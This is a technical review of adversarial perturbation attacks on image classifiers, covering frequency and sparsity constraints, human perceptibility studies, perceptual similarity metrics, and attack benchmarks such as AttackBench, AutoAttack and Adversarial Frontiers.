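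Heng and colleagues compared how often attacks transferred at similar image quality, measured by SSIM, a score of structural similarity between two images. They computed perturbations for ResNet-50 and tested them on three other networks, again a black-box setting. Among the images with the highest SSIM, the colour version of the harmonic attack transferred 43 percent of the time and CW 25 percent. In the lowest SSIM band they tested, the iterated sign attack transferred 53 percent of the time and the harmonic attack 45 percent.

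In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) tested whether such gains come from low frequencies or from searching a smaller space. They attacked the best defences from the 2017 competition while controlling which frequencies the perturbation could contain. The attacks improved only when the low frequencies were kept, and adversarially trained defences were about as vulnerable to these perturbations as undefended networks.

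Sharma and colleagues allowed changes of up to 16 grey levels per value, which permits a much larger L2 distortion than smooth CW's. This may explain why their result seems to contradict smooth CW's lower success on the adversarially trained Inception v3. They also note that the low-frequency changes are visible at this limit.

Restricting changes to low frequencies has a clearer benefit in black-box attacks. Guo and colleagues report that the boundary attack, which sees only the predicted label and tries random changes, needed a median of 4,020 queries per photograph on ResNet-50, but only 1,128 when restricted to low frequencies. The restricted version also made progress against JPEG compression and reduced colour depth, where the ordinary version made none.

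The linear case shows why a smoothness constraint can help a black-box attacker but hurt a white-box one. A random direction in a space of k dimensions captures, on average, only 1/k of the gradient's energy in that space. If the slowest 1/64 of the waves hold 40 percent of the gradient's energy, a random slow perturbation typically changes the margin about five times as much as a random unrestricted one of the same length. A white-box attacker has the gradient and does not need to guess, so the constraint only removes useful directions.

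### Constraints on rank and concentration

A constraint need not increase distortion if it keeps the gradient. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) starts from the linear formula, in which the smallest perturbation is a multiple of the difference between two logits' gradients. This perturbation therefore lies in the space spanned by the gradients of all C logits, which has at most C dimensions. For ImageNet, that is at most 1,000 of 150,528 dimensions, fewer than the cosine attack keeps at r = 1/8. Restricting the perturbation to this space still leaves θ at zero and does not increase the distortion.

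This space differs from image to image, and computing it requires full knowledge of the network. On a curved network it also changes during the attack, so an attack with many steps can leave the space it started in. Liu and colleagues' low-rank attacks are black-box. They estimate a useful space from another network and search randomly within it, so their gains don't show how much distortion a white-box attack needs.

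Liu and colleagues also computed white-box PGD and CW perturbations for 1,000 images and examined the relative change in singular values, which describe how much of a matrix lies along each of its main directions. On ImageNet, about 70 percent of the changes were close to zero. This sense of low rank differs from the one in the derivation. A single perturbation always lies in a one-dimensional space, even if its pixels form a matrix of full rank.

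Attacks with an L1 budget tend to make large changes to a few values. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) directly measures how much limiting the size of these changes hinders attacks in a white-box setting. It keeps the L1 budget fixed and also caps the change to each value.

A constraint that raises distortion in one norm can lower it in another. For w = (3, 4) and a margin of 10, the smallest L1 perturbation changes only the second value, by 2.5. If no value can change by more than 1.5, the attack changes the second value by 1.5 and the first by 1.33, for a total of 2.83. The L1 norm rises by 13 percent, while the L2 norm falls from 2.5 to 2.01.

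Three attacks were tested on six combinations of dataset and undefended network. In all 18 cases, the attack kept at least 95 percent of its uncapped success with a cap of 32 grey levels or less. The median share kept was 97 percent, and the median largest change fell by about 80 percent. For example, APGD's success on an ImageNet ResNet-50 fell from 89 to 85 percent with a cap of only 4 levels. Results varied more on adversarially trained networks, and on two of them APGD kept less than 95 percent of its uncapped success under every cap tested.

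The attack has to apply the cap during the search. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with a cap of 16 levels, FMN succeeded on 92 percent of the images when it applied the cap at every step. When Shirian and colleagues ran it without a cap and clipped the result, it succeeded on 4 percent. This supports Zhang and colleagues' warning against filtering a finished perturbation, but not their broader objection to filtering at each step.

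The cap sometimes raised the success rate. On ViT-B/16, an ImageNet classifier, APGD succeeded on 63.5 percent of the images without a cap and 78.75 percent with a cap of 32 levels, although the uncapped attack could also have used every capped perturbation. Shirian and colleagues attribute such results to the limited search and tested this on ResNet-50. A cap of 64 levels raised success there by 4 percentage points with one run per image, but by only 2 points with the best of five runs.

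## Whether smaller distortion means a less visible change

Zhang and colleagues designed smooth CW to make changes that people are less likely to notice. Its lower L2 distortion does not by itself show that the changes are less visible, because L2 distortion depends only on how much the pixel values change, while visibility also depends on where they change and in what pattern.

Turning three black pixels white in an Inception v3 input gives a distortion of 3, and so does changing every value by about 1.5 grey levels. Three white dots on a dark background are much easier to see. Visibility also depends on the surroundings, because texture hides noise that would show up on a clear sky, an effect vision researchers call masking.

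### When people first notice a change

In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) measured how strong a change to an image must be before people can see it. Participants looked at a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed a key to strengthen a change until they could just see a difference. The study used ten kinds of change, including perturbations from FGSM and PGD. Of the 68 people who took part online, 42 passed all the attention checks.

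L2 distortion alone does not determine visibility, because different changes to the same photograph can become visible at different distortions. On the macaw, the median threshold was 4.1 (about 2 grey levels per value) for PGD's perturbation and 17.3 (about 8.5 grey levels per value) for a change that moved every value towards mid-grey by the same amount.

The second change is uniform within dark areas and within bright areas, but has opposite directions in the two. Image-guided smoothing is meant to produce a similar pattern, so this result supports the idea that such a pattern can hide more distortion.

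Another comparison rules out every other p-norm as a measure of visibility. Changing 288 red values by equal amounts gives the same p-norm wherever those values are in the image. On the cat image, the median participant noticed the change at 62 grey levels when the values were scattered at random, but at 37 when they were around the eyes.

Participants knew to expect a change and could go back to the original, so the thresholds are probably lower than for someone who sees only the altered picture. As a rough guide, CW's average distortion of 4.91 on Inception v3 is close to the threshold for PGD on the macaw picture, and smooth CW's 3.00 is below it. BP's 0.28 is so far below it that smoothing might make no visible difference.

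### When people no longer recognise the object

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, tested whether people still chose the right label for an attacked image. They recruited 399 participants online and ran a separate study for each of three norms. Each participant chose one of ten labels for each of 25 small images.

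One group saw the original images. A second saw attacked images meant to fool only the network, and a third saw images with about the same distortion that were meant to fool people too. In the L2 study, both attacked versions had a distortion of exactly 6. The second group's images came from an attack that started from an image with high structural similarity to the original, while the third group's came from a starting image with low similarity. In the L0 study, one of the researchers edited the third group's digits by hand.

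| Study | Originals | Meant to fool only the network | Meant to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0: under 5% of pixels on average, MNIST | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2: distortion of 6, CIFAR-10 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity: change of 0.1, CIFAR-10 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The percentages are the share of correct labels. At the same L2 distortion, people made far more mistakes in the third group than in the second.

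However, a distortion of 6 is very large for CIFAR-10. It amounts to about 28 grey levels per value, and CW needed only about a tenth of it in the tests described earlier. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to fool people at lower limits. They also point out that people can choose the right label and still notice a change.

A large distortion can also be hard to see. Slightly shifting or rotating a CIFAR-10 image can produce an L2 distortion of more than 15, although the picture looks almost the same.

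### How the perceptual measures work

#### SSIM

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two images within small windows and averages the results. For a window x and its altered version x′,

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu\mu' + c_1)(2\sigma_{xx'} + c_2)}{(\mu^2 + \mu'^2 + c_1)(\sigma^2 + \sigma'^2 + c_2)},$$

where μ and μ′ are the mean brightnesses, σ² and σ′² the variances, and $\sigma_{xx'}$ the covariance. The constants keep the division stable. The brackets with $c_1$ compare brightness, and those with $c_2$ compare contrast and pattern. Identical windows score 1.

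The SSIM formula includes a form of masking. With the usual constants, $c_1 = 0.0001$ and $c_2 = 0.0009$, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 (about five grey levels) lowers SSIM to 0.69 in a perfectly flat window, but only to 0.995 in a textured window with a standard deviation of 0.2. Brightening a flat mid-grey window evenly by 0.02 gives 0.999. The L2 distortion is the same in all three cases, so where the image is flat, SSIM is higher for smooth perturbations than for noise of the same L2 size.

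SSIM also clearly fails in some cases. In an example from Sharif and colleagues, two pictures of different animals score 0.89, while the first picture and a noisy copy of it score only 0.77. In the study by Sen and colleagues, SSIM values varied clearly between changes that people could barely notice.

#### LPIPS

Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) compares two images by their activations inside a neural network instead of their pixels. *AEROBLADE* (2024), which uses LPIPS to detect generated images, describes the calculation. Both images go through a trained classifier such as VGG16, and LPIPS takes the activations from five of the classifier's layers. It multiplies each channel by a learned weight, computes the L2 difference between the images at each position, averages over positions and adds up the results from the layers. A lower score means greater similarity.

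The weights come from a large collection of human similarity judgements. According to *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018), deep features matched these judgements much better than SSIM and other older measures.

Distances between a classifier's activations can be a poor measure of how visible a change is, because attacks are designed to disturb those activations. Sen and colleagues measured such distances in Inception v3's last hidden layer. For an image of a macaw, the median distance was 13.6 for a just-noticeable PGD perturbation but 1.8 for just-noticeable red dots. LPIPS may be less affected, since it uses learned weights and often a different network from the one under attack.

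#### Perceptual colour distance

The CIEDE2000 formula estimates how different two colours look to a person. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* gives a rough scale for its values, on which people cannot see a difference below 1, need to look closely to see one between 1 and 2, and see one at a glance between 2 and 10. Attacks combine the differences at all pixels to score a whole image.

The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes a version of CW that uses colour distance in place of the L2 norm. Its perturbations can have a larger norm and still be hard to see. *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity* (2022) reports a total colour distance of 152.5 for CW and 90.6 for PerC-AL, an attack that minimises colour distance. Both attacks succeeded on about 99 percent of ImageNet images.

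Colour distance does not include masking by texture, because it compares each pixel only with the same pixel in the original.

#### Most apparent distortion

*Most apparent distortion* (Larson and Chandler, 2010) assumes that people judge high-quality and low-quality images differently. Viewers search the picture for distortion when it is faint, but if the distortion is obvious, they try to make out the picture despite it.

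Larson and Chandler's measure, MAD, estimates the visibility of faint distortions from the local brightness and the masking effect of local contrast. For strong distortions, it measures how much the local statistics of coarse and fine patterns have changed. It combines the two results into one score, and a lower score means a better match to the original.

### Which measures agree with people

Zhang and colleagues chose MAD because of the results in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*. For that study, Fezza's team attacked 12 photographs with six methods at five strengths each to make 360 images. In a laboratory, 18 people saw each image next to its original and rated the change from 1 ("very annoying") to 5 ("imperceptible"). The team then compared the average ratings with fifteen quality measures and three norms.

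| Measure | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MAD | 0.977 | 0.973 |
| PSNR | 0.962 | 0.958 |
| L2 norm | 0.914 | 0.958 |
| SSIM | 0.936 | 0.939 |
| L-infinity norm | 0.517 | 0.645 |

The linear correlations were computed after fitting a curve to each measure's scores.

Fezza and colleagues conclude that norms are unsuitable for judging how visible a perturbation is, which is fair for L-infinity but too harsh for L2. L2 ranked the images better than SSIM and every other quality measure except MAD and PSNR. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, is a logarithm of the mean squared error, so it must rank images of one size exactly as L2 does. Its higher linear correlation reflects only the change of scale.

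These correlations are high partly because the attacks ranged from undetectable to very strong. Any measure that grows with the size of the perturbation will rank such images fairly well, but it may still do badly on perturbations of similar size, where L2 thresholds can differ by a factor of four. None of the six attacks used image-guided smoothing, so the study does not show how well MAD measures the visibility of the perturbations that smooth CW produces.

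### The MAD scores of smooth CW

Smooth CW's image had a lower MAD score than CW's for 93 percent of the ImageNet photographs. Most of the exceptions had scores below 0.1, which Zhang and colleagues take to mean that both changes were almost equally hard to see.

Much of this improvement could come from smaller perturbations, since smooth CW also had lower L2 distortion on average. But on some photographs, smooth CW needed more L2 distortion than CW and still got a lower MAD score, so the pattern of the change must have made up for its size. Zhang and colleagues show examples of such photographs but do not count them. A test at equal L2 distortion would measure the effect of the pattern directly.

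The baseline here is again the poorly tuned CW, and nobody has published MAD scores for CW with better settings. The 93 percent figure therefore supports smooth CW only in comparison with a weak version of CW. It is also based only on MAD scores, with no panel of viewers to judge the images.

### Magnifying a perturbation without the original

Anyone who has the original image can subtract it and see the perturbation. Zhang and colleagues ask whether a person could find the perturbation from the attacked image alone if something made it easier to see. Their magnified image is

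$$\mathrm{mag}(x) = \frac{x - \mu(x)}{\beta\,\sigma(x) + (1-\beta)\,\sigma_{\text{all}}},$$

where μ(x) and σ(x) are the mean and standard deviation around each pixel, $\sigma_{\text{all}}$ is the standard deviation of the whole image, and β is 0.8. Bilateral filters supply the local values.

Subtracting the local mean leaves only fine variation, and the division amplifies it most where the image is flat. For example, if the whole image has a standard deviation of 0.25, the formula multiplies small deviations by about 19 in a patch of sky with a local standard deviation of 0.004. In a textured area with a local standard deviation of 0.2, it multiplies them by about 5.

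In Zhang and colleagues' example photograph, magnification reveals the noise from several popular attacks, but the smooth CW image still looks like the original at the same magnification.

This demonstration uses one photograph and no viewers, and it suits smooth CW particularly well. Magnification brings out fine noise in flat areas, and image-guided smoothing suppresses that noise. An even shift in a patch of sky mostly disappears when the formula subtracts the local mean.

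Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that an algorithm might detect statistical traces that people cannot see even with magnification. Their test is therefore little evidence of whether an automatic detector would catch the attack.

### Attacks with no limit on distortion

Some attacks don't use a norm and instead change the colours or content of a picture, aiming for a result that looks natural. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) tested whether people find such images natural. The 346 participants, who had first passed tests for colour blindness and comprehension, each rated 50 real photographs and 50 altered ones from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"), giving 34,600 ratings in total. They did not see the altered images beside their originals.

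Three of the attacks recolour the image, and the other three use diffusion models, a type of image generator. All six targeted an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

| Attack | Type | Success | Mean rating, altered | Mean rating, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 8% | −0.52 | 0.59 |
| SemanticAdv | Colour | 14% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 43% | −1.16 | 0.72 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
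| cAdv | Colour | 31% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| Natural Color Fool | Colour | 92% | −1.69 | 1.03 |

Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test, because failing to find a difference between two ratings would not prove that they are the same. An attack passes only if its average rating is demonstrably within 0.2 points of the rating for real photographs. All six attacks failed, and even AdvPP, the least noticeable, had a gap of 1.1 points.

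cAdv did better in an earlier user study. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019), viewers preferred cAdv's images to the originals 44 to 48 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no preference. Fazlija and colleagues suggest that the attacks may have had to make more obvious changes to fool their more robust network.

In their averages, the more successful attacks also tended to make changes that people spotted more easily, with a rank correlation of 0.83 across the six attacks. Six attacks are too few to settle the matter, but this seems to contradict their conclusion that an attack's success has no correlation with how hard it is to notice.

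Automatic measures matched human judgments poorly. A combined ranking from eight of them put Natural Color Fool first for quality, although people found it the easiest to spot. Among fifteen measures that compare each image with its original, even the most consistent rarely had a rank correlation above 0.3 with human ratings. The correlations in the 2019 laboratory study were much higher, perhaps because the comparisons here were made within each attack and viewers judged the altered images without seeing the originals.

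### Attacks that optimise a perceptual score

Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues (2025), in *DASH*, combine existing attacks instead of designing a new one. DASH runs ten attacks, including PGD and CW, and takes a weighted average of the resulting images. It passes this average to the next stage, where the attacks run again with different weights. The weights are learned by minimising

$$1.3\, f_t(x') + \bigl(1 - \mathrm{SSIM}(x, x')\bigr),$$

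where $f_t(x')$ is the network's confidence in the true class.

The table shows results on one adversarially trained CIFAR-100 network, with SSIM on a scale of 0 to 100. AdvAD is an earlier attack based on diffusion models. The average success covers the network alone and four versions of it that first clean the image, for example with JPEG compression.

| Attack | Success, network alone | Average success | SSIM | LPIPS |
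|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW, tuned | 100% | 84.1% | 94.4 | 0.015 |
| AdvAD | 82.2% | 79.1% | 83.2 | 0.029 |
| DASH | 100% | 99.8% | 94.4 | 0.014 |

DASH is clearly better than AdvAD, but against an undefended network it offers almost nothing over a well-tuned CW. Its main advantage is that its images still fool the network after cleaning. On ImageNet, DASH averaged 97.0 percent success with an SSIM of 96.5, while CW averaged 85.0 percent with a better SSIM of 97.8. CW also had the higher SSIM on all three CIFAR-10 networks. Nafi and colleagues themselves remark on how competitive CW is when carefully tuned.

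DASH also has to trade image quality for success. On the same CIFAR-100 network, a single stage averaged 52 percent success with an SSIM of 98.5. Two stages raised success to 99.5 percent and lowered SSIM to 94.6.

### Comparing attacks at equal success

If stronger attacks tend to be more visible, comparing the visibility of attacks at the same budget favors the weak ones. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* for comparing visibility at equal success instead. They study transfer attacks, which compute a perturbation on one network, the surrogate, and use it against others.

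With a budget of 16 grey levels per value, PGD averaged 32 percent success and an LPIPS of 0.155, while a stronger transfer attack called OPS reached 96 percent with an LPIPS of 0.293. The lower LPIPS suggests that PGD's changes were much less visible at that budget. When Dai and colleagues varied the budget from 2 to 32 levels, however, stronger attacks reached 32 percent success with much smaller budgets, and at that success rate they scored better than PGD on the reported quality measures.

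ST modifies existing attacks by penalising the largest change to any value. In a comparison by its developers at about 63 percent success, with a different surrogate, the version built on OPS had an LPIPS of 0.042, compared with 0.156 to 0.320 for three earlier attacks designed to be hard to notice.

ST usually leaves the largest pixel change at the full budget, so the improvement appears in the L2 norm but not in the L-infinity norm. For the MI-FGSM attack, ST lowered LPIPS by 31 percent and raised PSNR from 26.9 to 29.5, which corresponds to about a quarter less L2 distortion. Success rose slightly, from 42.9 to 44.2 percent.

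The argument applies equally to white-box attacks, since it means comparing their operating characteristics at the same success probability. The comparison of CW with smooth CW already meets this standard on the plain Inception v3, but not on the adversarially trained one.

The success rates from Dai and colleagues mix white-box and transfer results. Each is an average over the surrogate network, on which the attack is white-box, and seven other target networks. If PGD always fooled the surrogate, its 32 percent average would mean about 22 percent success on the other seven. The visibility scores are all automatic, and Dai and colleagues name tests with people as the natural next step.

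## What the benchmarks show across attack methods

Most comparisons between attacks come from papers that introduce one of them, and the results depend heavily on how the researchers set up the other attacks. For example, Zhang and colleagues reported an average distortion of 4.91 for CW on Inception v3 in one paper and 1.70 in another. Two benchmarks compare many attacks under common conditions. *AttackBench*, by Cinà and colleagues, scores individual attacks. *Adversarial Frontiers*, by Scionis and colleagues, combines attacks into ensembles and uses them to test defences.

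The benchmarks are not fully independent of the attacks they rank. The two teams behind them overlap and include inventors of DDN, ALMA, FMN and σ-zero, an L0-norm attack.

### A common test for 102 implementations

Cinà and colleagues collected 102 implementations of 20 attacks from six software libraries and from the attacks' inventors. They ran all 102 on five CIFAR-10 networks, using the whole test set, and 35 on four ImageNet networks, using 5,000 images. The AttackBench website gives a total of 815 comparisons, but these figures give only 650 (102 × 5 + 35 × 4).

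The benchmark limits each attack to 2,000 queries per image, and every attack except CW kept its default settings. Its software sits between the attack and the network and counts forward and backward passes. Once an attack uses up its queries, the software returns the correct class and a gradient of zero, so the attack can keep running but makes no more progress. The score uses the best perturbation from the whole run.

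### The attack frontier and the optimality index

No one knows the true minimum distortion for these networks, so the benchmark uses the best result from all the attacks. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the pool of attacks and $d_a(x)$ the distortion that attack a needs on image x, infinite if it fails. The attack frontier is the smallest of these distortions for each image:

$$d_{a^*}(x) = \min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} d_a(x).$$

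It describes an imaginary attack a* that always does as well as the best attack in the pool. In the notation of Scionis and colleagues, $\rho_a(\varepsilon; f)$ is the robust accuracy of classifier f when attack a may use a distortion up to ε, and $\varepsilon_{min}(f)$ is the smallest budget at which a* brings robust accuracy to zero. The area under the curve up to that budget is

$$\mathrm{AUREC}_a(f) = \int_0^{\varepsilon_{min}(f)} \rho_a(\varepsilon; f)\, d\varepsilon.$$

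A stronger attack has a smaller area. The attack optimality index compares the area that the attack removes with the area that a* removes:

$$\mathrm{AOI}(a, f) = \frac{\rho(0; f)\,\varepsilon_{min}(f) - \mathrm{AUREC}_a(f)}{\rho(0; f)\,\varepsilon_{min}(f) - \mathrm{AUREC}_{a^*}(f)}.$$

Here ρ(0; f) is the accuracy before any attack. The index is 0 for an attack that never succeeds within $\varepsilon_{min}$ and 1 for one whose curve matches the frontier. An attack's overall score is its average index over all the networks.

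In the earlier four-image example, attack A needed distortions of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and attack B needed 2, 2, 2 and 6, so the frontier is 1, 2, 2, 4 and $\varepsilon_{min}$ is 4. The classifier starts with an accuracy of 1, so the full area is 4. The area under A's curve is 2.5. The area under B's curve is also 2.5, because the integral stops at 4 and the distortion of 6 counts as 4. The frontier's area is 2.25. Both attacks therefore score (4 − 2.5)/(4 − 2.25) = 1.5/1.75, or about 0.86.

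Attack C, which succeeded only on the first two images, scores 1.25/1.75, or about 0.71. It had the lowest conditional average distortion of the three, but it ranks last because the index also penalizes failures.

#### Reading a score

The index has a simpler form. Each correctly classified image contributes the amount by which the attack's distortion falls short of $\varepsilon_{min}$, or nothing if it doesn't fall short:

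$$\mathrm{AOI}(a, f) = \frac{\sum_x \max(\varepsilon_{min} - d_a(x),\, 0)}{\sum_x (\varepsilon_{min} - d_{a^*}(x))}.$$

The hardest image therefore does not directly affect any attack's score, but it sets $\varepsilon_{min}$, which changes the weight of every other image. If the example had a fifth image on which A and B both needed a distortion of 20, A's score would rise from 0.86 to 0.99 and B's from 0.86 to 0.96, even though their results on the first four images were the same.

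Attacks with high scores can thus still differ considerably in distortion. If the hardest image needs ten times the average frontier distortion, an attack that always stays within $\varepsilon_{min}$ has an average distortion 36 percent above the frontier's at a score of 0.96, and 18 percent above it at 0.98.

#### The frontier may be too high

The frontier is only the best result so far, and a later attack may lower it. If a new attack fooled the classifier on the first of the four images with a distortion of 0.5, A's score would fall from 0.86 to 0.80.

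On small networks, an exact solver can find the smallest perturbation that changes the classification. In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) compared this minimum with the best result from seven simple methods, including PGD, CW and random noise. With the stronger of two sets of attack settings, the best L-infinity distance was on average 4.1 percent above the minimum on MNIST and 2.2 percent above it on CIFAR-10. The solver and the attacks together took about 45,000 CPU core-hours for networks with at most about 80,000 parameters.

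These results suggest that a varied pool of attacks can come close to the minimum distortion. However, Marro and Lombardi left out 12 percent of MNIST images and 16 percent of CIFAR-10 images because the solver could not prove that it had found the minimum, and attacks may do worst on those images. The gap could also be larger for the L2 norm or for networks with millions of parameters. Marro and Lombardi prove that deciding whether a successful perturbation exists within a given distance is NP-complete for networks built from a common type of unit, so exact answers for large networks are unlikely to become routine.

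### Which attacks came closest

Under the L2 norm, DDN came first on both datasets, though its lead on CIFAR-10 was tiny. The table shows the index for each network, multiplied by 100, using each attack's best implementation.

| Attack | Undefended | Certified | Calibrated | Obfuscated | Augmented | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDN | 98.0 | 88.7 | 97.9 | 83.2 | 96.6 | 92.9 |
| APGD | 97.9 | 81.1 | 96.6 | 92.8 | 96.0 | 92.9 |
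| APGD, targeted | 98.9 | 78.6 | 92.0 | 93.9 | 97.5 | 92.2 |
| PDGD | 97.9 | 82.3 | 97.7 | 84.0 | 96.8 | 91.7 |
| FMN | 97.5 | 85.2 | 93.7 | 81.2 | 96.4 | 90.8 |
| ALMA | 98.9 | 82.8 | 62.5 | 37.6 | 98.4 | 76.0 |

The certified network was trained to be provably robust, and the calibrated network was trained to be less confident on attacked images. The obfuscated network has a component that disturbs its gradient, and the augmented network was adversarially trained with extra generated images. Targeted APGD tries several wrong classes in turn and keeps the best result.

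Which attack ranks first depends on the networks included. Without the certified network, APGD would lead DDN by 95.8 to 93.9, but without the obfuscated network, DDN would lead by 95.3 to 92.9.

ALMA was the best attack on the augmented network and tied for first on the undefended one, but it did so badly on the calibrated and obfuscated networks that it missed the top five on average. Someone attacking an ordinary undefended classifier therefore has little reason to prefer DDN to ALMA.

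For the other norms, the highest-scoring attacks on CIFAR-10 were σ-zero for L0 (98.4), PDPGD for L1 (93.2) and targeted APGD for L-infinity (97.6). On ImageNet, σ-zero and targeted APGD again scored highest for L0 and L-infinity, while APGD narrowly beat PDPGD for L1, 98.0 to 97.3.

#### How CW did

CW was not among the top attacks, but its results depended strongly on the network and the library. AdvLib, CleverHans, Foolbox, ART and TorchAttacks are libraries of attack code. An asterisk marks a success rate below 80 percent.

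| CW from | Undefended | Certified | Calibrated | Obfuscated | Augmented | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvLib | 96.0 | 58.2 | 81.3 | 79.0 | 94.4 | 81.8 |
| Foolbox | 95.8 | 58.3 | 77.0 | 67.3 | 94.4 | 78.6 |
| CleverHans | 95.5 | 44.0* | 95.2 | 61.2* | 95.5 | 78.3 |
| ART | 84.8 | 46.6* | 88.6 | 58.0* | 68.8* | 69.4 |
| TorchAttacks | 65.3 | 60.3* | 44.8 | 69.3* | 84.4* | 64.8 |

On the undefended network, three of the five versions came within about three points of the best attack, even though 2,000 queries are a hundredth of what Carlini and Wagner allowed for the gradient steps alone. This fits the other evidence that CW's 4.91 on Inception v3 came mostly from its settings rather than the method. The comparison is indirect, because the table covers small CIFAR-10 images and the appendix of *AttackBench* has no equivalent table for photographs.

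The low scores have several causes. ART computes the gradients of the two logits in CW's loss separately, so each step uses more queries and fewer steps fit under the limit. On the undefended network, ART's version made about 475 forward passes, compared with 999 for AdvLib's. TorchAttacks' version stopped long before the limit, after only about 201.

The scores with an asterisk may be too high. On the undefended network, TorchAttacks' version of APGD made one forward pass and no backward pass. Its 5.2 percent success rate apparently comes from images that the network already misclassified. Such an attack should score 0 by definition, but the appendix gives it 66.2. Cinà and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy, and similar errors could affect other attacks that often fail.

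### The same attack in different code

Two implementations of the same attack can differ in score much more than the best attacks differ from each other. On ImageNet, APGD scored 95.9 under L2 in AdvLib but 36.2 in the original implementation. Under L-infinity, the scores were 97.0 and 39.1.

Cinà and colleagues point to the loss, which is cross-entropy in the original code and the difference of logits ratio (DLR) in AdvLib. DLR rescales the margin in the same way as ALMA. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced both APGD and DLR in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They show that cross-entropy can be so flat on a very confident network that the computer rounds almost every entry of the gradient to zero, a problem that DLR avoids. On one CIFAR-10 defence, dividing all logits by a constant left the network's decisions unchanged but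 restored the gradient and made PGD far more effective.

The loss probably does not explain the whole 59.7-point gap, which is an average over four ImageNet networks, three of them adversarially trained. Even if the scores differed by the maximum of 100 points on the one undefended network, they would have to differ by an average of 46 points on the other three. But Croce and Hein found that under L2 the choice of loss made only a marginal difference on networks trained to resist L2 attacks. On CIFAR-10, the original code even had a higher average score than AdvLib, 92.9 against 90.8.

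Scores for other attacks varied as much between implementations. BIM, an iterated gradient attack, averaged about 88 on CIFAR-10 under L2 in Foolbox and 23 in ART. On the undefended network, FMN scored 97.6 with its original code and 66.2 in Foolbox. Cinà and colleagues also found programming errors. For example, one version of DeepFool crashes on certain class labels, and the original code of another attack crashes if it cannot find a misclassified starting point for every image.

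Rounding may explain one of the differences. AdvLib has two versions of DDN. One is labelled NQ, which probably means "no quantisation", i.e. that it skips rounding to whole pixel levels. The NQ version scored 98.0 on both the undefended and the calibrated network, while the ordinary version scored 93.3 and 82.4.

Running time also depends on how the attack is implemented. On the augmented CIFAR-10 network, the original APGD took 709 seconds and AdvLib's version took 277 seconds, about the same as DDN.

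A paper that reports beating "APGD" or "CW" therefore reveals little unless it names the implementation and its settings.

### What the strong attacks have in common

Nearly all the top-ranked attacks normalise the gradient or otherwise keep its size from affecting the step length. They also tend to shrink their steps during the run, and none of the first-place attacks uses a fixed step size. Only a few use momentum or Adam.

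CW and smooth CW, by contrast, use Adam with a constant learning rate. PGD2's normalised gradient may be another reason it outperforms both.

Successful attacks share these features, but Cinà and colleagues did not measure the effect of each one separately. Normalisation alone is not enough. FGSM discards the gradient's size entirely, but it scored only about 45 on the undefended CIFAR-10 network because it takes a single step and cannot correct its direction.

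### AutoAttack and RobustBench

*AttackBench* measures the strength of attacks, but most people who run attacks want to know how robust a classifier is. For that, the usual tool since 2020 has been AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein built from four attacks:

- APGD with cross-entropy
- APGD with a targeted form of DLR, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn
- FAB, a minimum-norm attack, also aimed at nine classes
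- Square Attack, a black-box attack with up to 5,000 queries per image

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail within a fixed distortion budget. Square Attack does not use gradients, so it can expose a defence that merely masks them.

APGD adjusts its step length automatically, so the user has nothing to tune. The step length starts at twice the budget, and APGD decides whether to halve it at set checkpoints, which in a run of 100 steps are steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step length if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint and the step length was not halved there.

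Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 classifiers it was more than ten percentage points lower. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences but do not claim it finds the worst case.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public leaderboard with more than 120 evaluated models. It ranks classifiers by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack at one budget per norm, and its organisers invite others to submit stronger attacks designed for a particular defence. The standard L2 budgets are 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3.0 for ImageNet, which both amount to about two grey levels per value.

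A fixed ensemble may use many queries on attacks that add little. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) uses an algorithm to choose attacks from AutoAttack's components and set the number of steps for each, but still for a single budget.

### Adversarial Frontiers

In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues extended this idea to whole curves. Their pool contained seven minimum-norm attacks: σ-zero, DDN, FMN, ALMA, PDGD, PDPGD and the minimum-norm version of APGD. It also included runs aimed at each of the nine most likely wrong classes and, for most of the attacks, five runs from random starting points.

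#### Building an ensemble

Running everything would cost far too many queries, so a greedy algorithm builds a smaller ensemble. It starts with no attacks. At each step, it considers giving one attack more queries and computes the gain per added query:

$$g = \frac{\overline{\mathrm{AOI}}(\mathbf{q}') - \overline{\mathrm{AOI}}(\mathbf{q})}{\hat q - q_a}.$$

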